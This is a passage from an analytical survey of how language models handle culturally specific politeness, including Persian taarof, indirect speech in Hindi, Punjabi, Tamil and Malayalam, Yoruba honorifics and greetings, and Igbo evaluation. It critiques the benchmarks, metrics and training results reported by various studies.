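The headline 40-point gap comes from English prompts. The larger models evidently knew a good deal about taarof but did not apply it in English, so an Iranian chatting in Persian would have received more tactful replies than a tourist asking in English how to answer a taxi driver. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, nevertheless cites the gap as a clear demonstration that models trained mainly on English default to direct, English-style manners. The survey does not cite a retest on newer models, and none seems to have appeared.

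*TARAZ* (2026), a Persian question-answering benchmark, treats the gains as confirmation that models do better when the language of the question matches the culture. That is probably part of the explanation, but Persian also has stock polite phrases, such as *qabeli nadare*, so a model may be performing taarof by completing a familiar exchange. Asking in Persian for a reply in English, and in English for a reply in Persian, would help separate the two explanations.

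More Persian training text did not have the same effect. Dorna scored slightly below the ordinary Llama 3 in English and gained less from Persian prompts.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues found a more worrying pattern in a related pair of models. Their benchmark, DivanBench, covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. For each one, it presents a scene in which someone follows the custom and another in which someone breaks it. The model must classify whether the person in each scene acted according to tradition.

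| Model | Accepts the correct scene | Rejects the violation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| Dorna2 8B, its Persian-adapted version | 91% | 30% | 60.5% |

Dorna2 accepted most scenes, so it scored much higher than the model it came from on correct scenes but worse overall. Five of the other six models, all with 7 to 12 billion parameters, were also better at accepting correct scenes than at rejecting violations. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian writing mostly mentions traditions approvingly, so models learn to accept anything that sounds traditional. They did not test this explanation or report results for taarof separately from the other customs.

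### Gifts, compliments and women

All five models in TaarofBench did best on gifts. Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also involve refusing a gift at first, so the models may have encountered this rule in many languages. The models did worst on requests and compliments, where they tended to ask directly or simply say thank you.

The researchers tested the models on 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in a character's gender. GPT-4o gave the expected reply to 43.6 per cent of women and 30.9 per cent of men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku to 46.4 and 32.7 per cent. The other three models also gave the expected reply to women more often, but the differences were not statistically significant.

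Higher scores with women do not necessarily mean that a model is more polite to them. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that men customarily pay. When a female colleague offered to share her lunch, it declined, saying that sharing food was inappropriate "given our genders". Taarof calls for an initial refusal, but this one could well offend her. In both cases the rule is the same for men and women, and the prompt had not specified the gender of the model's character.

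The yes-or-no grading can't distinguish such replies from good ones. Earlier research cited by Sadr and colleagues suggests that some Iranians may use more taarof with women, but that would not justify the reasons the models gave.

### Polite and still wrong

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a classifier that labels text as polite, somewhat polite, neutral or impolite. It labelled 84.5 per cent of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met the taarof expectations. At least 42.8 per cent of the replies therefore received one of the two polite labels but failed the benchmark.

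The two measures disagree because Polite Guard scores only the tone of the reply. It classifies "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some" as polite because the wording is friendly and appreciative. The mistake is accepting a colleague's lunch at the first offer, and recognizing it requires knowing what was said before and what reply Iranians expect.

The classifier's training made this worse. According to the *Polite Guard* page, Intel trained it on artificial customer-service conversations, in which a cheerful "yes, please" is nearly always fine. Intel says it can't guarantee the classifier's accuracy outside customer reviews, product reviews and corporate communications.

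Sadr and colleagues conclude that conventional politeness metrics can't detect violations of taarof. They tested only one such metric, on text it was not built for, but the conclusion probably holds for any classifier that scores a reply in isolation. A company that used one to check its Persian chatbot could get excellent scores for a model that always accepts a taxi driver's polite offer of a free ride, which taarof expects the passenger to refuse.

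### Can training teach taarof?

Sadr and colleagues then tried to improve Llama 3 8B in three ways. The simplest was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt, one for each topic. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good replies. The third was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning in which each scenario comes with a good reply and a bad one. DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

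loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) / P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) / P₀(bad))])

P is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and P₀ is the probability that the original model gave it. The constant β controls how strongly the comparison counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the probability of the good reply relative to the bad one rises above what it was in the original model.

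The researchers used 345 scenarios for training and 105 for testing, and kept all three versions of a scenario in the same set. The training data consisted of 532 labelled replies, some from the five models and some written by GPT-4. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Llama 3 8B | Test: taarof called for (78) | Test: taarof out of place (27) | Training: taarof called for |
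|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29 (37%) | 17 (63%) | 39% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 45 (58%) | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 46 (59%) | 21 (78%) | 94% |
| DPO | 62 (79%) | 19 (70%) | 68% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model the training scenarios. The model scored 94 per cent on those and 59 per cent on new ones, only one scenario more than it got right with 12 examples and no training. DPO did much better. The score where taarof is out of place also rose slightly, so the model had not just learned to refuse everything.

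Sadr and colleagues describe DPO's score of 79 per cent as approaching the native speakers' 82. The comparison is weak because the native speakers answered a different set of scenarios. The 105 test scenarios are also only 35 originals in three versions each. If the model tends to pass or fail all versions of a scenario together, the margin of error on the DPO score is about 15 points. Even with that margin, the score is a large improvement over 37 per cent.

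It is less clear what the model learned. The researchers say that training helped models internalise the principles of taarof, but the test scenarios have the same format as the training scenarios and many of the same rules. A model that had learned only to refuse first, insist on paying and play down compliments could answer a large share of them. GPT-4 also wrote two-thirds of the scenarios and some of the training replies, and then graded the results.

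The published replies look more like learned polite responses than general competence in taarof. When a friend at a cinema offered to buy the popcorn, the DPO model insisted on paying because "You're a guest in our home". The judge accepted the reply because the model had insisted, even though the reason didn't fit the setting. After supervised fine-tuning, the model still accepted strawberries from an elderly neighbour at the first offer, which breaks one of the most basic rules of taarof.

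Learned rules can still be useful, and a tourist who knew three good ones would manage most taxi rides. Any training of this kind, including fine-tuning on register in Bangla, needs a test that a model can't pass with the rules alone. For taarof, a tester could repeat an offer until the model ought to accept it, or keep the driver's words and change the facts. For example, if the driver says there is nothing to pay and the app has already charged the passenger's card, she should thank the driver and get out.

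## Indirect refusals and requests in four Indian languages

In taarof, a refusal can be the first step towards accepting, whereas a Hindi speaker can decline an invitation with what sounds like a cautious yes. When a woman replies *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try"), most Hindi speakers would hear a polite no. The language models that Singh, Kumar and colleagues tested in *VakyArth* (2026) interpreted her reply as an acceptance.

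The models made a similar mistake in Tamil. A guest gets up to leave, and the host asks *enna avasaram* ("what's the rush?") as a request to stay longer. The models took it as a real question about whether there was an emergency.

Linguists call refusals, requests, offers and promises speech acts, because the speaker does something by speaking. Both of these are indirect.

Other sources support the reading of the Hindi reply. Scroope's *Indian Culture*, a guide for Australian readers, lists "maybe" and "I'll do my best" among the ways Indians say no. In *Politeness Models in Indian English*, Valentine found that speakers hedge and argue both sides of a question to avoid open disagreement. But the same words can be sincere, for instance if the woman doesn't yet know whether she can leave work early.

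Hints may be less typical of Hindi requests than of refusals. For *(In)directness of Requesting in Hindi*, Kumari and Reddy (2012) asked 162 people on a Delhi campus to write down what they would say. The plain imperative made up 69 per cent of requests to strangers to move up in a queue and 27 per cent of requests to friends for money, while hints made up about 6 per cent of each. These results contradict Singh and colleagues, who write that South Asians rely heavily on indirect speech acts to be polite. Kumari and Reddy explain that an honorific verb such as *dijiye* ("give") already shows respect, so the speaker can be clear and still polite. Asking someone to move up in a queue is also a very small imposition, and people may not speak as they write on a questionnaire.

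### How VakyArth works

VakyArth has 578 items covering five phenomena: 185 items in Hindi, 125 in Punjabi, and 134 each in Tamil and Malayalam. One native speaker of each language wrote that language's items from scratch, and the four writers reviewed them together. Most items mix in some English, as *try karungi* does.

| Phenomenon | What the model must work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech acts | What the speaker is doing | A mother finds her son in bed at 11 a.m. and asks in Hindi whether today is a holiday. She wants him to get up. |
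| Social pragmatics | What kinship, gender, status or custom requires | In Malayalam, a friend's older sister is *Anjana chechi* ("Anjana, elder sister"), because *Anjana* alone is disrespectful. |
| Implicature | What the speaker implies | A Hindi-speaking teacher tells a pupil he has conquered a fort by passing an exam. |
| Deixis | What a word such as "here" refers to | Hindi *kal* means either "yesterday" or "tomorrow". |
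| Coherence | Which sentence comes next | A Tamil paragraph describes a meal on a banana leaf, course by course. |

There are three tasks. In the multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four interpretations. In the inference task, it reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the passage (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In the translation task, it translates the text into English.

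Singh and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B from 2024, Qwen3 32B and Command A from 2025, and Gemma 4 31B and Sarvam-105B from 2026. Sarvam-105B had special training in Indian languages. Each prompt contained three worked examples because, in trials without examples, the models often failed to follow the required answer format. The researchers tested none of the leading commercial models, and no later results for those models seem to be available.

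### Scores for speech acts and social pragmatics

The table gives the five models' average accuracy, calculated from their published scores. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on multiple choice and 33 per cent on the inference task.

| | Speech acts: multiple choice | Speech acts: inference | Social pragmatics: multiple choice | Social pragmatics: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 98% | 58% | 90% | 33% |
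| Punjabi | 71% | 33% | 83% | 20% |
| Tamil | 51% | 47% | 64% | 33% |
| Malayalam | 80% | 56% | 80% | 29% |
| Gemma 4 alone, all four languages | 97% | 55% | 91% | 31% |

Gemma 4 was the strongest model in multiple choice and answered 36 of the 37 speech-act questions correctly. In Hindi, the five models together made one mistake in 50 answers. So if the "let's see, I'll try" item is one of the Hindi speech acts, nearly all the models that misread it must have done so in the inference task. The paper doesn't say which format it used for this item or for the Tamil host's question.

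The scores imply that each model answered only six to eleven questions per language and format for these two phenomena. A score of five out of nine has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. The gap between the Hindi and Tamil speech-act scores is too wide to come from chance variation in the models' answers, but the Tamil writer may have written harder questions.

Some of the errors resemble those in the taarof test. In one example, a young Malayalam speaker at a wedding accepts money from an older relative while saying *ithonnum vendaayirunnu* ("this wasn't necessary"). Custom requires the protest, but the models interpreted it as a real rejection of the gift.

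### Why the inference task is harder

A multiple-choice question includes the right interpretation among its four options, so the model only has to choose it. In the inference task, the model has to work out the implied meaning itself and then decide whether a statement fits it. For example, the reply "let's see, I'll try" seems to support the statement "She will come to the party" unless the model recognizes that the reply may be a refusal.

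Models sometimes choose the wrong meaning even when the right one is listed. In one Tamil item, a mother tells departing guests *kai nenachittu ponga* ("wet your hands and go"), which is an invitation to eat before they leave. The options were that she was asking them to wash their hands, eat there, eat at home, or bathe. Three models chose eating at home and two chose washing hands.

The literal interpretation was usually one of the three wrong options. Where Singh and colleagues could clearly identify it, the models chose it in 59 per cent of their wrong answers, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. This is good evidence that the models err towards the literal interpretation, although people who answer wrongly might do the same, since it is often the most believable wrong option.

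The inference scores are harder to interpret. Contradiction is the correct label for 57.5 per cent of the inference items, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat all five models, none of which averaged more than 47 per cent. On those items, the models chose contradiction only 23 per cent of the time and entailment 54 per cent. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the models reading the text literally. But a model that answered "entailment" too readily about any text would make the same errors. Adding plainly worded contradictions to the test would show which explanation is right.

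Some of the labels are also debatable. In a Punjabi item, an aunt says *tu taan bada kamzor lag reha hai* ("you look quite thin"), and models must judge the statement that she was mocking the speaker's health. The expected label is contradiction, because elders say this out of concern. The paper's main text reports that all five models took the remark as mockery, but its detailed results show that only Llama 3 did. The other four answered "neutral", which is reasonable, since an aunt could say these words unkindly.

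The comparison between formats isn't fully controlled either. Judging by the item counts, each item seems to appear in only one format, so the inference items may simply be harder. Testing the same remarks in both formats would show how much the options help.

### Translating a hint without understanding it

Translation scores often did not match the other results. On Tamil speech acts, Gemma 4 and Command A both scored 0.82 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, but Gemma 4 got eight of the nine multiple-choice questions right and Command A only four. On Malayalam speech acts, Sarvam-105B scored only 0.38 on COMET but got seven of the nine questions right. Its Malayalam translations scored about as badly on all the other phenomena, which suggests a general problem with its output.

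The mismatch arises partly because many hints still work when translated literally. "What's the rush?" can be a request to stay in English too, and "let's see, I'll try" can be a soft no. A model can therefore translate both sentences well without identifying what the speaker wants. The prompt was only for translation, and its examples were plain sentences such as "They worked together", so the model had no instruction or example for spelling out a hint.

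Literal translation fails when English has no matching convention. "Wet your hands and go" is accurate word for word, but an English reader would not recognize it as an offer of a meal.

### What COMET misses

The other reason for the mismatch is the metric, COMET. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a language model trained to predict the score a human would give a translation. It compares the translation with the original and a human reference translation. According to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024), it learns from scores given in past translation competitions. COMET can give a high score to a paraphrase that BLEU would penalise, but it can also give a high score to an output that closely resembles the reference except for one small change that reverses its meaning.

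Singh and colleagues had native speakers rate translations from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the speaker's intention, and published cases where COMET's scores conflicted with these ratings.

| What the speaker meant | Model's translation | COMET | Native speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam: "Don't come here; stay where you are, I'll come there" | "Come here; you stand there, I will come there" | 0.78 | 1 |
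| Punjabi: "Don't take Surinder's advice; he is a complete fool" | "He made a fool of himself by not listening to Surinder's advice" | 0.76 | 1 |
| Tamil: Your friends are already eating outside, so go and join them | "all your friends are coming, you are also going to join them" | 0.65 | 1 |

All three translations are fairly fluent, but each loses an instruction. The Malayalam translation reverses it, the Punjabi replaces it with a criticism, and the Tamil turns it into a prediction. Most of the mistranslated content was explicit in the original, such as the word "don't". None of the published cases comes from the speech-act items. They show that COMET can give a high score to a translation with the wrong meaning, but not that it does so when a translation is correct word for word and misses a hint.

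COMET's scores agreed well with the raters' judgments. Across 416 translations by four of the models, the rank correlation was 0.86, where 1 would mean that both put the translations in the same order. It was 0.87 for both speech acts and social pragmatics, and slightly lower for implicature (0.83) and deixis (0.81). These figures probably make COMET look better than it is. Some models translated very badly, and a metric that could only separate garbled English from fluent English would still have a high correlation. Ranking only the fluent translations would be a harder test.

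Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, ran a test closer to this with English idioms translated into nine languages, none of them Indian. For "when pigs fly", they compared a literal French version with the real French idiom, "when hens have teeth". A reference-free version of COMET from 2022 gave literal translations higher average scores in all nine languages, by 22 per cent in French. Gemma 4 31B, used as an automatic judge, preferred the real idioms in all nine. The COMET version in VakyArth did have a reference, which should help if the reference makes the implied meaning clear. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) nevertheless considers COMET unreliable for culturally loaded expressions, because it tends to favour conventional phrasing.

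Other automatic metrics can also miss differences that native speakers notice, even in the output of newer models. In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite English answers in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. The two models scored almost equally on similarity to the English originals, at 0.790 and 0.786 respectively. Native speakers gave 10.7 points out of 12 to GPT-5.5 and 9.3 to Claude, mainly because GPT-5.5 sounded more natural and used a more suitable register. The size of the gap is uncertain because each language had only one rater, and the raters saw a small sample chosen partly for known problems, while the similarity scores covered every answer.

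### Latin letters

VakyArth presents every item in Latin letters, so the models read *dekhte hain* rather than देखते हैं. This is realistic, at least for Hindi. In *Script Gap* (2025), Khullar, Desai and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the Hindi messages sent to an Indian maternal health service were in Latin letters. They also found that models judged the urgency of messages less accurately in Latin letters than in the native script, with gaps of up to 24 points in Nepali.

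Singh and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions in native script, and accuracy rose from 70.6 to 76.5 per cent. The effect was very uneven, with Qwen3 gaining 23 points in Malayalam and Command A gaining 18 in Tamil but nothing in Hindi. Some of the models' apparent misunderstandings of Tamil and Malayalam speakers were therefore probably trouble with the spelling. Most of the errors remained, though, and the inference task has no native-script version for comparison.

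### The missing human baseline

Nobody measured how well ordinary speakers do on VakyArth's multiple-choice and inference questions. The correct answers in each language are based on one person's judgment, reviewed by colleagues with different native languages. The translation ratings also come from one person per language. The raters and writers may be the same four people, since the paper describes them in the same terms.

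A Korean study shows why models' results should be compared with people's. In *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the same multiple-choice test to 52 people and twelve models from 2023 and 2024. The people averaged 77.6 per cent, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 71.9. In one item, a restaurant employee tells people waiting outside, "It's sold out." The researchers' intended answer was that the employee was suggesting they eat elsewhere, but all 52 people and all twelve models chose the answer that the employee was giving information. Without the human results, the item would have looked like a failure shared by every model.

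In VakyArth's inference task on social pragmatics, all four models in the error analysis failed 15 of the 36 items (about 42 per cent). These items may test customs that no model has learned, or native speakers may also disagree with the item writer's answers. A few dozen speakers of each language could settle this by answering the same questions. Their answers would also show how many Hindi speakers hear "let's see, I'll try" as a refusal when they know nothing else about the woman who said it.

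## Respect and greetings in Yoruba

In Yoruba, a daughter addresses her mother as *ẹ*, the plural "you". Adebayo (2022), in *Women's Language or Powerless Language*, describes a child's use of the singular as a "first-degree taboo".

Yoruba has polite pronouns, unlike most African languages on Helmbrecht's map. Helmbrecht's *Datapoint Yoruba / Politeness Distinctions in Pronouns* records that speakers use the plural pronoun to address one person who is older, senior or of higher social status. About 50 million people speak Yoruba, mainly in Nigeria, but Jimoh, De Wille and Nikolov (2025), who review 105 studies in *Bridging Gaps in Natural Language Processing for Yorùbá*, class it as low-resource because annotated text and models trained on Yoruba are scarce.

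### One elder, plural "you"

Adebayo's examples come from *Ẹfúnsetán Aniwura*, a 2005 film about a powerful woman chief in nineteenth-century Ibadan.

| Who is speaking | Sentence | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter to mother | *Ìyá mi ẹ káàbọ̀* | mother / my / you (plural) / welcome | "You are welcome, my mother" |
| King to chief | *Séríkí ọ lọ́rọ̀ọ́sọ?* | Séríkí / you (singular) / have something to say | "Séríkí, you have something to say?" |
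| Chief to king | *Mo kíi yín o bàbá wa* | I / greet / you (plural) / (particle) / father / our | "I greet you, our father" |
| Angry chief to king | *Ààrẹ kí ni mo se fún ọ gan-an?* | Ààrẹ / what / (focus) / I / do / for / you (singular) / exactly | "Ààrẹ, what exactly did I do to you?" |

In the last sentence, the chief drops the plural to challenge the king. The king treats the visit as an insult to the whole city and orders the chief's house destroyed.

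Children are expected to use the plural for their parents, younger people for older ones, subordinates for their superiors and wives for their husbands. A wife is also expected to use it for any of her husband's relatives born before the wedding. These rankings can conflict. Adebayo writes that a king's authority overrides age, so the chiefs of Ife use the plural for a king who is far younger than most of them.

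A minor position of authority may not outweigh age. Agwuele (2024), in *Grayness Is Aged, Bearded Is Adult*, tells the story of Mr Ola, a youthful-looking Yoruba man in Illinois who volunteered at his church. The volunteer coordinator, a woman at least 20 years younger than him, called him by his name and used *o*. He put up with this for a long time, then told her that he was closer to 60 than 50 and should perhaps make way for younger people. She knelt, called him "sir" and used *ẹ* from then on.

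The coordinator evidently knew the rule but misjudged his age. A chatbot asked to write "a message to Mr Ola" would have even less information about his age, since it cannot see him.

The pronoun *ẹ* doesn't always show respect, because it is also the ordinary plural "you". In COERLL's *Yorúbà Yé Mi* (2012), a University of Texas textbook, a mother says *Ẹ káàárọ̀ o* ("Good morning") to her son and daughter, using *ẹ* because she is addressing two people, not to honour them. The third-person pronoun *wọ́n* has the same ambiguity. It means "they", but a speaker also uses it respectfully for one person, as in *Wọ́n wà*, said of a father who is well.

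### A greeting for every occasion

Many Yoruba greetings combine *kú* with a word for the time, the weather or what the other person is doing. These examples are from COERLL.

| Greeting | Built from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *káàárọ̀* | *kú* + *àárọ̀* (morning) | In the morning |
| *kú òtútù* | *kú* + *òtútù* (cold) | In cold weather |
| *kúuṣẹ́* | *kú* + *iṣẹ́* (work) | To someone working |
| *kúùjókòó* | *kú* + *ìjókòó* (sitting) | To someone seated |

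To greet an elder, the speaker puts the respectful pronoun *ẹ* before the greeting. Boys also prostrate themselves and girls kneel. In one of the textbook's dialogues, Tádé says *Ẹ káàárọ̀ o, bàbá* to his father. His father replies *Káàárọ̀ o, Tádé. Ṣé o sùn dáadáa?* ("Good morning, Tádé. Did you sleep well?"), using the singular *o* for "you". Thanking someone also requires a choice of pronoun, and Tádé thanks his father with the respectful *ẹ ṣé* rather than *o ṣé*.

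A person who is greeted has to reply. Opoola and Adeoye found in *A Sociolinguistic Consideration of Intermediation in Greeting Discourse among the Yòrúba* that this duty is so strict that others answer for toddlers, the very sick and the bereaved. A king on his throne may stay silent while an attendant tells the visitor *Ọba ń kí ọ* ("The king is greeting you").

A junior is also supposed to greet first. In *Endangered Language and Culture*, Onadipe-Shalom describes a boy who walked past an adult without a word on his way to visit a friend. The friend was out, and the boy found it very hard to go back past the same adult. The duty has exceptions. In one of COERLL's exercises, a mother speaks first when she comes home and finds her son there, and Onadipe-Shalom writes that the head of a traditional household goes round the compound exchanging greetings with everyone.

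Native speakers make mistakes too. One mother told Onadipe-Shalom that she had asked her daughter what to say to a friend whose father had died. The girl proposed *ẹ kú òkú*, which adds the word for a corpse to the greeting formula. The right condolence is *ẹ kú àṣẹ̀yìndè*. In Thomas's terms, this was a pragmalinguistic failure, because the girl knew she should offer the family condolences but used the wrong words.

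### "Father has gone quiet"

Yoruba speakers usually report a death indirectly. *FEED PETs* (Lee, Shode and colleagues, 2023) gives the example *Ẹ ṣara gírí, bàbá ti dákẹ́* ("Be brave, father is dead"), whose second half literally means "father has gone quiet". The same verb is literal in *A kò gbọdọ̀ dákẹ́* ("We should not be quiet"), so a reader has to infer the death from context.

Lee and colleagues collected 1,942 Yoruba passages containing possible euphemisms, about two-thirds of which were used euphemistically. They trained three small language models to distinguish euphemistic uses from other uses. The best, mBERT, reached an F1 score of 0.73. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. The best score for American English was 0.85, but the two datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

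The Yoruba score may also overstate how well mBERT used context. Of the 129 expressions in the data, 62 were euphemistic in every passage, so a model could have memorised those without using the words around them. Scores for only the ambiguous expressions, such as *dákẹ́*, would be more informative. The models are much older and smaller than current chatbots, and the task did not require them to break bad news themselves.

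### Greetings mistranslated as deaths

Early translation systems translated the *kú* in Yoruba greetings as "die", which is what the word means on its own. *ε kú &lt;mask&gt;* (Akinade, Alabi and colleagues, 2023) reports a January 2023 test in which Google Translate rendered a sentence meaning "Good morning and compliment for this period" as "Die every day, and die at this time." Meta's NLLB rendered it as "You have died, and you have died to this hour."

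The researchers collected 160 greetings, and native speakers wrote five sentences using each one. An expert translated all 960 greetings and sentences into English. The test set had 40 greetings and their example sentences, 240 items in all, and none of those greetings appeared in the training set.

They tested Google Translate, a small version of NLLB, and a copy of M2M-100 that other researchers had already fine-tuned on Yoruba. They then fine-tuned M2M-100 further on 600 of the greeting items. Three native speakers rated how much of the meaning each translation kept and whether it preserved the greeting.

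| System | Film dialogue (BLEU) | Greetings (BLEU) | Greeting preserved | Meaning preserved (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 31.1 | 9.5 | 11% | 2.0 |
| NLLB | 27.2 | 5.0 | 9% | 1.9 |
| M2M-100 | 34.7 | 4.3 | 5% | 1.7 |
| M2M-100, fine-tuned on greetings | 26.1 | 29.7 | 35% | 2.8 |

All three original systems did far worse on greetings than on ordinary film dialogue. M2M-100's film dialogue score of 34.7 is inflated because its training data included the same transcripts, but the gap also appears in the other two systems' scores.

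Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but the almost sevenfold rise in BLEU overstates the improvement. Raters still found the greeting missing from about two-thirds of the translations. Part of the rise probably came from the model learning "Compliment for", a phrase the translator often used. Many of the reference translations begin with it, as in "Compliment for escaping danger my friend", and a system gets some credit for those words whatever follows them. The fine-tuned model also used the phrase when it translated a birthday greeting to a man named Olúwadámiláre as "Compliment for today's anniversary of God's goodwill".

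But the score on film dialogue fell by more than eight points. A company that wanted better greetings would need to mix in other text and check that ordinary translation had not become worse.

These results are old and don't cover any of the chatbots that people use in 2026. The study also tested translation only from Yoruba into English, where *o kú* and *ẹ kú* come out the same, so a system could have scored perfectly without ever choosing between them. A system has to choose when it translates into Yoruba, for example when someone wants to send "Good morning, how are you?" to a grandmother.

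### Sixty-five scenarios

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on Yoruba customs with 65 multiple-choice questions, each in both English and Yoruba. The questions cover 11 topics, including greetings, respect, food, oaths and pregnancy. In one, Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters the room and does not greet him.

| Option | What it states | How the researchers built it |
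|---|---|---|
| Correct norm | Ade must greet at once, because a junior always greets a senior first | Local experts supplied the rule |
| Commonsense default | Ade may wait, because the person entering usually greets those seated | The researchers removed the cultural details and asked a model such as ChatGPT |
| Cultural distractor | Ade must not greet until the elder acknowledges him | The researchers mixed elements of related customs with invented details |

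The two kinds of wrong answer let the researchers distinguish a model that falls back on general manners from one that accepts a made-up tradition. They tested GPT-5, from 2025, and two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without worked examples. The paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of answers.

| Model | Language | Correct | Commonsense default | Cultural distractor |
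|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | English | 64 (98.5%) | 0 | 1 |
| | Yoruba | 58 (89.2%) | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 62 (95.4%) | 2 | 1 |
| | Yoruba | 58 (89.2%) | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 55 (85.9%) | 6 | 3 |
| | Yoruba | 34 (52.3%) | 6 | 25 |

Llama's English answers add up to 64, so one was probably missing or unreadable.

Llama did badly in Yoruba, scoring 52 per cent, but it was not guessing throughout. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about 22 right. Llama got 34, which guessing would achieve only about once in a thousand attempts. Gali and colleagues call the score "barely above random chance", which would be true if each question had two options.

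With only 65 questions, the margins of error are wide. GPT-5's true accuracy on questions like these in Yoruba could plausibly be from 79 to 95 per cent, and Llama's from 40 to 64 per cent. Llama's drop from English to Yoruba is far too large to be chance. GPT-5's drop of six questions is borderline, and Gemini's drop of four could easily be chance. The table therefore gives no reason to rank either GPT-5 or Gemini above the other in Yoruba, and only moderate reason to think that either does worse in Yoruba than in English.

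The order of the options may also have affected the scores. The researchers wrote the correct answer first, and the paper does not report shuffling the options afterwards. If the correct answer was usually A, a preference for that position could have raised the scores, which is also a concern in the Bangla pronoun test. The sample reply in the prompt also has A as its answer. However, the order does seem to have varied. In a question about a man who comes home and finds his wife sitting, Llama chose C and rejected A as a generic English greeting, so A sounds like the commonsense default rather than the correct answer.

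### Weak knowledge of customs or weak Yoruba?

Gali and colleagues attribute the lower Yoruba scores mainly to cultural confusion, because the models chose more distractors in Yoruba but hardly any more commonsense answers. The counts support that pattern, but Llama chose the right custom in 55 of the English questions, so it evidently had much of the cultural knowledge. It had more trouble using that knowledge in Yoruba, which looks more like a problem with the language than cultural confusion. Average accuracy in *NaijaFacts* was also lower in Yoruba than in any other language tested.

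Poor comprehension alone doesn't explain Llama's errors. If it had picked at random whenever it didn't understand a question, its 31 wrong answers in Yoruba would have split about evenly between the two wrong options, but 25 were distractors. Llama may have recognised enough words to identify an option as being about Yoruba custom without understanding the whole option. The distractors could also have been in a position that Llama tends to choose. Running the questions again with the answer options in every possible order would show whether position was a cause.

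GPT-5 chose the commonsense option once in 130 answers, and even Llama chose it in fewer than one in ten. The paper also infers from the steady commonsense scores that the models have a measurable bias towards universal common sense, but such low rates suggest the opposite.

The question about the returning husband may have more than one correct answer. In its English explanation, Llama mentioned two of the options, *ẹ kú ilé* and *ẹ kú ìjókòó*. It chose the second, a greeting for someone seated, which was probably the expected answer. The first could also be correct, since COERLL gives *kúulé* as what a person coming home says to someone already there. Both greetings, as Llama quoted them, begin with *ẹ*, although a husband in Adebayo's film addresses his wife in the singular.

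Llama also gave the wrong meaning for the greeting it chose, explaining *ẹ kú ìjókòó* as "Welcome, I have returned". A model can therefore choose the correct option but misinterpret the phrase, an error that would matter as soon as it had to use the phrase.

### Knowing the rule and speaking by it

In AfriNORM, the model answers a question about what Ade must do by choosing a lettered option. GPT-5 could correctly answer that Ade must greet the elder and still, when asked to write the greeting, follow it with *Ṣé o sùn dáadáa?*, the question Tádé's father put to his son. Ade would then greet the elder promptly and in perfect grammar, but addressing an elder as *o* would be rude. The benchmark would not detect this error because none of its scores depend on Yoruba that the model writes.

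The Javanese tests give some reason to expect such a gap, since explaining the speech levels to GPT-4o hardly improved its conversations. Yoruba should be easier in one way, because a writer needs only a few respectful words.

| Use | To a friend or a child | To one elder |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | *o* | *ẹ* |
| Emphatic | *ìwọ* | *ẹ̀yin* |
| Object | *ọ* | *yín* |
| "Your" | *rẹ* | *yín* |

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models choose the right pronoun when they write in Yoruba, so it is unknown whether they tend to be too familiar, as in Javanese, or too formal, as in Bangla.

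Such a test would be easy to set up. The tester could ask AfriNORM's question about Ade, then have the model write the conversation and check whether Ade says *ẹ* or *o* to the elder. The test should also include scenarios that call for *o*, such as an elder speaking to a child.

Grading would be harder, because a program can't simply count the pronouns. Besides being the ordinary plural, *ẹ* can be a short form of the singular "your". In Adebayo's film, Ẹfúnsetán orders a slave who has threatened her to hand over his machete, *mú àdá ọwọ́ ẹ wá* ("give me the machete in your hand"), and the *ẹ* conveys no respect. Only a tone mark distinguishes *o* ("you") from *ó* ("he", "she" or "it"), or *rẹ* ("your") from *rẹ̀* ("his" or "her"), and people often omit tone marks in everyday writing.

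An automatic judge might be able to grade such cases, but GPT-4o's errors with Bengali honorifics are a reason to test the judge carefully first. People should grade at least a large sample, as they did with open answers in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026).

The choice of graders would affect the results. AfriNORM includes no human scores, and younger Yoruba speakers might not get 64 out of 65 themselves. *The Limitations of Yoruba-English Bilingual Undergraduate Students* (Adegbite and Akinwale, 2014) studied 120 students at a Nigerian university because of bilingual speakers' limited ability to express Yoruba greetings. So, as with Javanese, the graders should include older people as well as students.

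## Native speakers and automatic judges in Igbo

About 30 million people speak Igbo, mainly in southern Nigeria. Grading open answers about Igbo culture requires someone who knows both the language and the customs. An automatic judge, a language model that grades other models' output, is cheaper. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, published in October 2026, compares the two. Its benchmark, CAB-Igbo, has 296 questions drawn from community sources and checked by native speakers.

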